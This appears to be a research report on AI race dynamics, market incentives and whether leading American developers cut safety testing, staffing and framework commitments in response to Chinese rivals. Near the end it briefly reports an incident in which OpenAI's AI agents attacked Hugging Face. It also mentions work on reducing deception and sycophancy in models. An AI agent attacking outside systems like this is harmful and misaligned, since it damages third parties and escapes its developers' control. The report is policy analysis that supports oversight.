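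The link between the players' choices is better supported. A player who had been safe had about 83 percent higher odds of making an unsafe choice if the opponent had just made one, enough to raise an even chance to about 65 percent. This could affect leaders as well as followers. An American company might cut testing because it sees a Chinese rival release models with little testing, even if its lead hasn't changed. The experiment can't show that one player's choice caused the other's, but it suggests that a rival's conduct may matter more than how close the rival is.

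## When would cheaper computing or more competition raise safety spending?

Cheaper computing can make AI safer if extra computing improves safety faster than rising performance makes safety harder to achieve. Competition can also help, because a business loses money when its AI model fails and may pay more for one that fails less often. But this incentive applies to ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. It gives customers little reason to pay for protecting outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with a model's help.

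### What cheaper computing does to safety

Most models of an AI race treat each company's resources as fixed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead lets companies buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so if there are two companies and one has twice the other's performance, it wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but if any company causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every company suffers a loss.

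Two equations describe what the computing buys:

performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and it can be negative if only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work.

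If a company doubles its computing for both purposes, the extra safety work multiplies its odds by 2^α, while the stronger model divides them by 2^(θβ). For identical companies, the result is:

cheaper computing makes AI safer when α > θ × β

Jensen and colleagues didn't prove this. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, and the rule held in all of them.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold is θ = 1. Two companies each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster costs each of them half the value of the prize. The price of computing then falls by 75 percent. Solving the equations on each side of the threshold gives:

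| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of no disaster before the price falls | 81% | 81% |
| Chance of no disaster afterwards | 85% | 79% |
| Computing used for safety | 3.4 times as much | 4.4 times as much |
| Computing used for performance | 4.4 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| Money spent on safety | down 16% | up 9% |

When θ is 0.5, the companies spend less on safety but get much more of it. When θ is 1.5, they spend more, but not enough to offset the risk from stronger models, so safety falls. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a company's models are becoming safer.

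Efficient training also differs from cheap computing because methods like DeepSeek's get more performance from the same computing, which corresponds to a higher *B*. If a new method doubled *B* for both companies, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 81 to 77 percent, even when θ is 0.5. Neither company would gain on the other, but both would have a stronger model to make safe. The method would do less harm if it also made safety research more productive.

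It isn't clear which side of the threshold real companies are on. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied how safety improves with computing far less than how performance does. They cite an experiment in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. That suggests α and β may be close, at least for everyday behavior, but θ is still unknown.

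### When a subsidy ends the race

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the race safe. If its computing becomes so cheap that rivals practically can't compete, it no longer needs to put performance first and can afford a great deal of safety work. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent as the price the favored company pays for computing approaches zero. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If a stronger model would earn the company more even without rivals, it would still have a reason to put performance first.

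A smaller subsidy can backfire, because it helps one company race without persuading the other to give up. In one set of simulations, one company is twice as productive as its rival and a subsidy halves the price of computing. When θ is very high, it is safest to give no subsidy. When θ is moderately high, it is safest to subsidize the stronger company, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap between them and encourages both to cut corners on safety.

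If θ is low and either company can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker company instead, because subsidizing the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to neglect safety. A narrower gap between American and Chinese developers could therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder stronger models are to control.

It is sometimes better to subsidize the less careful company. A company that fears disaster more will keep doing its safety work under pressure, while a less worried rival may cut safety work to keep up with it. Subsidizing the less worried company can relieve that pressure. However, if one company greatly underestimates how hard safety is, and only the winner's model can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the more realistic company.

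### Why a business might pay for a safer model

In Jensen's model, companies compete for a prize and have no customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with clients. If the chatbot gives a client bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

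The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then add safety training suited to its own work before competing for travelers. The developer pays nothing when an accident happens, but a safer model saves the agencies money, and the developer can bargain for a share of the savings.

The agencies want more safety when accidents cost them more. If doubling the safety training data always halves those costs, an agency whose accidents are four times as expensive will want twice as much data. The model therefore predicts little demand for safety in routine jobs where mistakes cost little.

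The developer may do too little safety training because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it collects half the saving through a subscription fee, and four times as much of its data is only twice as useful to the agencies. If the agencies also do some safety training of their own, the developer does about a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's total profit.

Competition among the agencies instead raises safety investment. Safer models lower an agency's costs, which lets it take business from its rivals, so each agency invests more than it would if they all decided together. With five agencies selling fairly similar services, the total safety training behind each agency's model is 53 percent above that jointly chosen level, according to the formulas.

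Adding competitors can also reduce safety. Going from two such agencies to five reduces the total safety work behind each model by 17 percent, because each agency sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs. The effect can reverse when there are many agencies, because the developer's training benefits all of them. With enough customers, the developer does most of the safety work, and each new customer gives it a reason to do more.

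### Rival developers and free models

The competition in Tsoy's main result is between travel agencies, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese competition makes American AI developers less careful. Tsoy discusses rival developers only in an appendix. There, a rival's offer forces the developer to lower its fee but doesn't change how much the developer invests in safety, because extra safety work still saves customers the same amount and the developer still receives the same share of that saving.

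This would be good news for American developers under price pressure, but it assumes that customers find it hard to switch. If switching were easy, developers would undercut each other until none made a profit. The assumption fits large companies better than individual programmers, who can switch easily.

In the same appendix, open-weight models are another alternative that customers can use in negotiations. As long as customers stay with the developer, a free model lowers the developer's fee but not its safety investment. Customers who switch generally end up with less safety in total, because they lose the benefit of the developer's training and don't fully replace it. Gan gives a more favorable view of openness, in which companies slow down when they publish every finding immediately.

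Losing customers would affect the developer's safety spending more than lowering its fee would. In the subscription example, a developer that lost half its customers would cut its safety training by about three-quarters, since fewer buyers would benefit from it. A Chinese model that wins over an American company's customers is therefore a greater threat to the company's safety spending than one that only gives those customers more bargaining power.

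### What buyers do

Buyers have good reasons to pay for reliability. Suppose an AI model costs $0.04 per attempt and a company pays an employee $10 to check each result. Raising the success rate from 60 to 90 percent would save the company $5.58 per finished task, more than a hundred times the cost of an attempt. But success rates depend on the model's ability as well as safety work, so paying for reliability isn't necessarily paying for safety.

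Consumers say they would pay for some protections. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied the following values:

| Protection | Value per month |
| --- | --- |
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
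| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No use of conversations for training | $2.97 |

The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. This fits Tsoy's prediction that buyers want more protection when a failure would do them more harm.

Users' actual behavior showed much weaker demand for privacy. Although more than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Even in the hypothetical choices, price was the most common main reason, at 38 percent. Zou works at the company Profound. The survey measured privacy and advertising preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about demand for reliability or protection against attacks.

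Trust doesn't guarantee market share. Among users who ranked both assistants, 59 percent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users in the survey, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* suggests that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it commercially. The effect of that focus is hard to separate from the quality of its models, since Claude was the first choice for a third of coding tasks.

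The evidence on business buyers is less direct. Many have moved work to cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, but they may still care about safety. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on American servers, which keeps its data away from the Chinese developer. A company can also add its own filters, or use the cheap model only for work where mistakes do little damage.

A developer can also lose sales over how it handles data, as Mowshowitz suggests happened with Fable's data retention terms. But those terms affect the customer's own information, so a customer's objection to them is weak evidence of whether it would pay for other people's safety.

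### Safety for customers and safety for outsiders

Customers have the strongest reason to pay for safety work that prevents their own losses, but developers also do safety work that mainly protects people who never bought or used the model.

| Safety work | Who is harmed if it fails | Customer's reason to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing wrong answers | The customer and its clients | Strong |
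| Protecting customer data | The customer and its clients | Strong |
| Keeping an AI agent within its instructions | The customer and sometimes outsiders | Partial |
| Refusing to help with a cyberattack | The victims of the attack | Weak |
| Testing for loss of control over a model | Potentially everyone | Weak |

The two kinds of safety overlap. Training that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files may also stop it from breaking into someone else's system. But a refusal that protects outsiders can make a model less useful to the buyer, and a catastrophe would hurt people whether or not they had paid for a safer model. Each customer therefore has a reason to let others pay for safety.

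Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less common with more safety training. Even these errors affect the developer's decisions only if they cost a customer money, so public harm that leads to no fine or lost sale doesn't change what the companies spend. Moving existing legal liability from customers to the developer wouldn't raise safety investment, because the developer would charge higher fees. New liability could raise investment, but it could also lower it by making the product less profitable.

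Race models can also leave out losses to the public. Even the common rule in Gan's model counts only the companies' losses. A rule that counted everyone's losses might be stricter.

Buyers sometimes penalize a developer for restrictions meant to protect others. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the US government named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. The paper says the government did not want private companies' usage policies to control AI for national security. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March 2026.

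A company's owners also have mixed incentives. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A disaster that destroyed the company would hurt its shareholders, but they would bear only a small part of the total harm. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

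Protection for outsiders therefore depends largely on laws, or on a developer's willingness to give up some profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty allows Anthropic to pay for safety work that no customer wants, but doesn't set how much it must spend. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

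## How much do leading companies spend on safety, and has it fallen?

Outsiders don't know how much the leading American developers spend on safety, so they can't tell whether spending has risen or fallen. The clearest sign of decline is that OpenAI's testers reported in April 2025 that they had days to evaluate a new model instead of months. But the companies have kept publishing safety research at about the same rate or faster, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Chinese competition may have contributed to OpenAI's shorter tests, though most accounts blame American rivals.

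### What the AI Safety Index measures

The most detailed comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They use company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a survey. Of these five companies, only xAI did not answer the survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the areas they know best. They grade against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, but each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six area grades.

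The table compares the July grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The risk assessment area covers testing for dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B | C+ |
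| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | D− |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment both fell from B to C+, but that doesn't prove they tested less. The panel of experts that graded them gained a member between the two editions, and the experts may have weighed the evidence differently.

The grades also measure what companies disclose, not what they spend. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor transparency, and that it has to accept companies' official reports as true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A strict panel would probably give every company lower grades, which matters less when comparing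 companies.

### Safety staff

The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. None of the American companies gave a number. OpenAI listed its subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named some of their teams. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Outside estimates depend heavily on which employees are counted. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a rough estimate that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, worked full-time on safety, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) described investment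 in safety roles as tiny next to the money going into more powerful systems.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a narrower count and found 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The broader estimate for OpenAI, from about a year later, is thirteen times as high. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition, since a broad count can include people who build filters or investigate misuse. Measuring a trend would require counts that use the same definition every year, and no such series exists for these companies.

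Most news about safety staff is about departures. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports, citing a former researcher, that nearly half of the OpenAI employees who once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. More departures followed in early 2026. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026), a critical account, describes the end of a seven-person OpenAI team that had worked to keep the company's practices in line with its mission. The team's leader became "chief futurist". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February, writing that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

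The companies lost experienced people in these departures, which may indicate that safety staff were losing influence. The departures don't show that the number of safety staff fell, because a company can replace the people who leave, and the press rarely reports new hires.

### Total spending and its share

The amount of computing that companies devote to safety is even harder to track than the number of safety staff. None of the Index's 37 indicators measures it, and the survey has no question about it.

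The Future of Life Institute lists some grants to outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund set up by Britain's AI Security Institute for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in that much revenue in less than two hours, on average. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, but that money also covers areas such as health. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated program of this kind at Meta or xAI.

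Even if companies published their safety budgets, the numbers could support opposite conclusions. For example, You's estimate of fourfold annual growth implies that Anthropic's computing bill, nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, was about $2.5 billion a year earlier. The safety shares below are invented for illustration.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
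| All computing | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Safety's share (invented) | 5% | 2% |
| Computing for safety | $125 million | $200 million |
| Computing for everything else | $2.375 billion | $9.8 billion |

In this example, Anthropic's spending on safety rises by 60 percent while safety's share of total spending falls by 60 percent. A critic could cite the fall and a company spokesperson the rise, and both would be correct. Because total spending quadruples, the share would have to drop below 1.25 percent for safety spending to be lower than the year before.

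Whether the amount spent on safety matters more than its share of company spending depends on the work. A study of how a model represents deception costs about the same whether the company has a million customers or a billion, so the amount matters more. Monitoring customers' use of a model becomes more expensive as use grows, so a safety budget that grows more slowly than the business may cover less of the risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the wider industry, where safety tests and company policies have increased but have not kept pace with the spread of AI.

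### Published safety research

Publications are one of the few things outsiders can count consistently over several years. The Future of Life Institute counts technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from systems that pursue the wrong goals. It excludes papers on hallucinations (facts a model invents) and the reports that companies publish with new models. The last column extrapolates the count for the first five months of 2026 to a full year.

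| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | 2026 at the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 | 55 |

The total didn't fall in the year after DeepSeek released R1, and it was on course to rise in 2026. But the numbers are small, and a paper can appear many months after a company paid for the work. The list's compiler also changed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created it for the website AI Lab Watch, covered publications up to July 2025, and the institute's staff added the later ones.

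For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger had an AI model sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share of these publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Yet Anthropic published nearly twice as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, by the institute's count. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may have started writing more about its products, which could lower the share without any cut in safety research.

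Money may also buy more safety research than it used to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this works for more of the field, a company could do more safety research with the same staff, and it would spend more of its safety budget on computing than on salaries, so its headcount would understate its effort. However, the agents had a clear score to improve, and much safety research concerns problems nobody yet knows how to measure.

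### Testing time before release

The best-known evidence of a cut is about OpenAI's safety testing. In April 2025, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, and that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, went through six months of testing, while testers of the o3 model had days, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

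OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the change, since a program can do in an afternoon the questioning that once took people weeks, but it doesn't explain why testers had fewer resources. Some tests, such as trials that measure whether a model helps untrained people carry out a dangerous task, also take time no matter how much computing power a company has.

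The testers also complained about how OpenAI had handled a commitment to train special versions of its models on dangerous material, to find out how much help a determined misuser could get. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done this training for GPT-5.5, its main model in spring 2026. It had instead tested a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, an approach it considers appropriate for a model whose weights it keeps private. It did train its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on dangerous material.

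Another complaint was that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of a model and then kept developing it. OpenAI said those versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Google DeepMind told the institute that it too had made "very minor" changes to a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model's summary report. It publishes more detail in its full safety reports, but the latest of these covers Gemini 3.0 Pro, the last release it considers a new flagship. A company that releases frequent updates could therefore make its models considerably more capable between full reports.

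In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside tester had before a release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", though the options also included more than three and more than five weeks. That is longer than the few days reported in 2025, but it doesn't show that testing time has recovered, because the survey covered only the outside tester with the most time, while the Financial Times' sources described the experience of several testers, including some OpenAI employees.

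### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need time, a version of the model without its filters, permission to ask many questions and the freedom to publish what they find. OpenAI told the institute that it had given testers of GPT-5.5 a version without the usual safety training, along with the model's visible reasoning where they needed it. Google DeepMind turned off the relevant safety filters for its testers but didn't offer a version without safety training. Both companies limited the number of requests and had the final say over what their own reports included about the tests.

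The evaluators' independence varies too. OpenAI reported no financial ties to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or to the American and British government testers. It didn't say the same about the other organizations it used. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators but says the payments don't depend on what they conclude.

Evaluators can also run short of qualified testers, and when they do, more access from the companies won't lead to more testing. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

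Outside evaluators' access improved considerably in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

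An outside evaluator working inside the company can study a model during training, so outside scrutiny can increase without further delaying release. A company racing its competitors can therefore agree to this more easily than to longer testing. It also means that the number of days between training and release is a less complete measure of testing.

### Did Chinese models cause the changes?

Of the apparent cuts, only the shorter testing at OpenAI came to light soon after a major Chinese release.

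| Date | Change | Timing against Chinese releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By August 2024 | Nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety have left OpenAI | At least five months before R1 |
| April 2025 | Testers describe having days to evaluate OpenAI's models | Three months after R1 |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI loses a seven-person team, and a senior safety researcher leaves Anthropic | About a year after R1 and months before Kimi K3 |
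| October and November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI take in outside evaluators | Three to four months after Kimi K3 |

The losses at OpenAI in 2024 came before R1, so they can't have been a response to it. The losses in early 2026 came during strong Chinese competition, but the available explanations concern decisions and disagreements inside the companies. The new access for evaluators is a change in the opposite direction. It followed the strongest Chinese release up to that time, but OpenAI's run of incidents with its AI agents earlier in the year may have had more to do with it.

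Even the April 2025 case is doubtful. The Decoder and City AM both named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to keep up with. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), published five days after the Financial Times report, singled out open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek but offered no separate evidence. The claim is plausible, since DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed the industry only three months before, but it shows how easily a report about competition in general can be retold as one about China.

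The comparison with GPT-4 also covers a period that was mostly before R1. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 25 months before the report, and R1 appeared 22 months into that period. If testing time had fallen steadily from 26 weeks to one, it would have been down to about four weeks when DeepSeek released R1, so 22 of the 25 weeks lost would have gone before then. But the published accounts give only the two endpoints, and the cut may not have been steady. If OpenAI's testers still had months with o1 in September 2024, the case that DeepSeek caused the cut would be much stronger.

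Chinese competition may also have affected safety work without causing a visible cut. A company that would have hired 100 more safety researchers without a close rival might have hired only 50 with one. Its safety staff would still have grown, and outsiders couldn't tell that it would otherwise have hired another 50.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful record would list, for every major model since 2023, when its final version was ready, when each group of testers had access, and when it was released. Companies would also need to report quarterly figures for safety staff and computing, using one fixed definition. This information would show whether and when safety effort fell, but not why.

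To isolate the effect of Chinese competition, researchers could compare models that face it with models that mostly don't. OpenAI's cheaper models have close Chinese substitutes, while its best model has fewer. Suppose that after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI cut testing from 20 days to 10 for a cheap model and from 30 days to 26 for its best one. The estimated effect would be:

(10 − 20) − (26 − 30) = −6 days

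The subtraction removes changes that affect both models equally, such as faster automated tests or pressure from Anthropic. It works only if the two models' testing times would have changed by the same number of days without Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also put some pressure on OpenAI's best model, so the calculation would tend to understate the effect. With only a few major releases a year, one unusual model could change the result.

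Internal documents would be better evidence of motive. A manager's message shortening a test because of a DeepSeek release would link that cut to a specific rival, as would a schedule that changed the week after Kimi K3 appeared. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to see such records if their agreements cover release decisions, and to publish what they find if the agreements allow it.

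## Have companies loosened their safety promises because of rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their written safety promises, but their policies don't tie the changes to Chinese rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that one company's pause could do more harm than good if others carried on. Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's chief executive was talking about American companies when he described how close the race was.

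### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. A safety framework sets out which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. To keep this promise, Anthropic would have to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

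The promise had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | How rivals affect the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic stops | Exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development threatens imminent catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic stops | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
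| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to stop | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors |

Anthropic widened the exception three months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. Anthropic could also rewrite the whole policy at any time.

Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to competition for some of the other changes. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter one favored frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first used its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that they didn't have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level didn't depend much on such theft. A company under pressure might well give technical reasons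 for a change it wanted anyway, but the changelog doesn't show that Anthropic did.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are close for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation there. They differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test how its models behave and do other work, but a company could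 do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page. An appendix lists what the company promises in three situations.

| Situation | Promise | Will Anthropic delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
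| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

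The two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If that continues, the promises could soon apply.

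Neither promise to delay covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation that worries people about cheap Chinese models. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model. Its American competitors are about to finish theirs, and all of them can make a strong argument for safety. DeepSeek will have an equal model in five months but can't make such an argument. If five months counts as "soon", Anthropic has no duty to delay, because one of its competitors, DeepSeek, lacks a strong argument for safety. If it doesn't, DeepSeek's model doesn't count yet, and Anthropic has to match the American companies' protection before it goes ahead. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", so Anthropic would decide which case applies.

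Anthropic also has to be confident about its competitors before either promise applies, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. Even a careful competitor can therefore weaken the promises by being secretive.

Anthropic can still pause in other situations. It added a sentence saying so in April 2026 and called the change a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). It says it would "strongly consider" a pause where the appendix doesn't require one.

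### Anthropic's reasons for the change

The policy describes a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone can't achieve what they could together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others released models without strong protection, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit. By its own account, Anthropic dropped the promise because it considered this situation likely enough to plan for, though it "has not yet arisen".

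When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it also cited difficulties less related to rivals. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models appeared before such trials finished. The American government had moved slowly on safety and was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

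A company without rivals could respond to all of these difficulties by waiting for better tests, new laws or government help. Waiting hurts a company mainly because other developers don't stop. So competition matters even when companies give other reasons for loosening their promises.

But the collective action argument assumes that careless developers would keep advancing if Anthropic stopped. This assumption is less true of developers that depend on distilling Anthropic's models, though they can switch to distilling another company's models.

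### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. If OpenAI hasn't worked out what safeguards a Critical model requires, it has to "halt further development" until it does.

The company announced the competitor clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it has to:

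- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI doesn't mention open-weight models here, but they fit the clause well. Once a dangerous model is free to download, a criminal OpenAI turns away can use it instead. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would then add little to the overall risk, which makes the third condition easier to meet. A rival that keeps its weights private can still fix weak safeguards later, which isn't possible for copies people have already downloaded.

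Chinese models lag in hacking, which limits how much OpenAI could loosen its safeguards. If the best open-weight model is six or seven months behind, its release might justify weaker safeguards on OpenAI's models from half a year earlier, but not on a new OpenAI model that can do much more damage.

OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, and any use would require a public acknowledgment. Its most visible application of the framework in 2026 made its safeguards stricter. On August 18, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking, and an incident in which its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level and needed stronger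 safeguards.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the same events led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework. The competitor clause may therefore change. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI accepted that overhead within weeks of cutting the prices of two models, so price pressure didn't prevent at least this safety expense.

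### Google DeepMind and Meta

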